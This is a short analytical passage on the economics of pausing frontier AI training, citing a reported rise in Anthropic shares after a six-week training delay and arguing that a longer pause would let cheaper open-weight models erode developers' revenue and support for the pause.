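Investors didn't seem to fear a short delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay and proposed a speed limit. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors' reaction to a six-week delay at one company is a poor guide to how they would react to a year-long halt at all of them.

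In a longer pause, cheaper models would catch up. If Chinese developers matched the American frontier within a year and published their models' parameters, use would keep growing while the revenue that funds frontier training shrank. American developers would then have a strong commercial reason to demand an end to the pause, at about the time their government would fear losing its lead.
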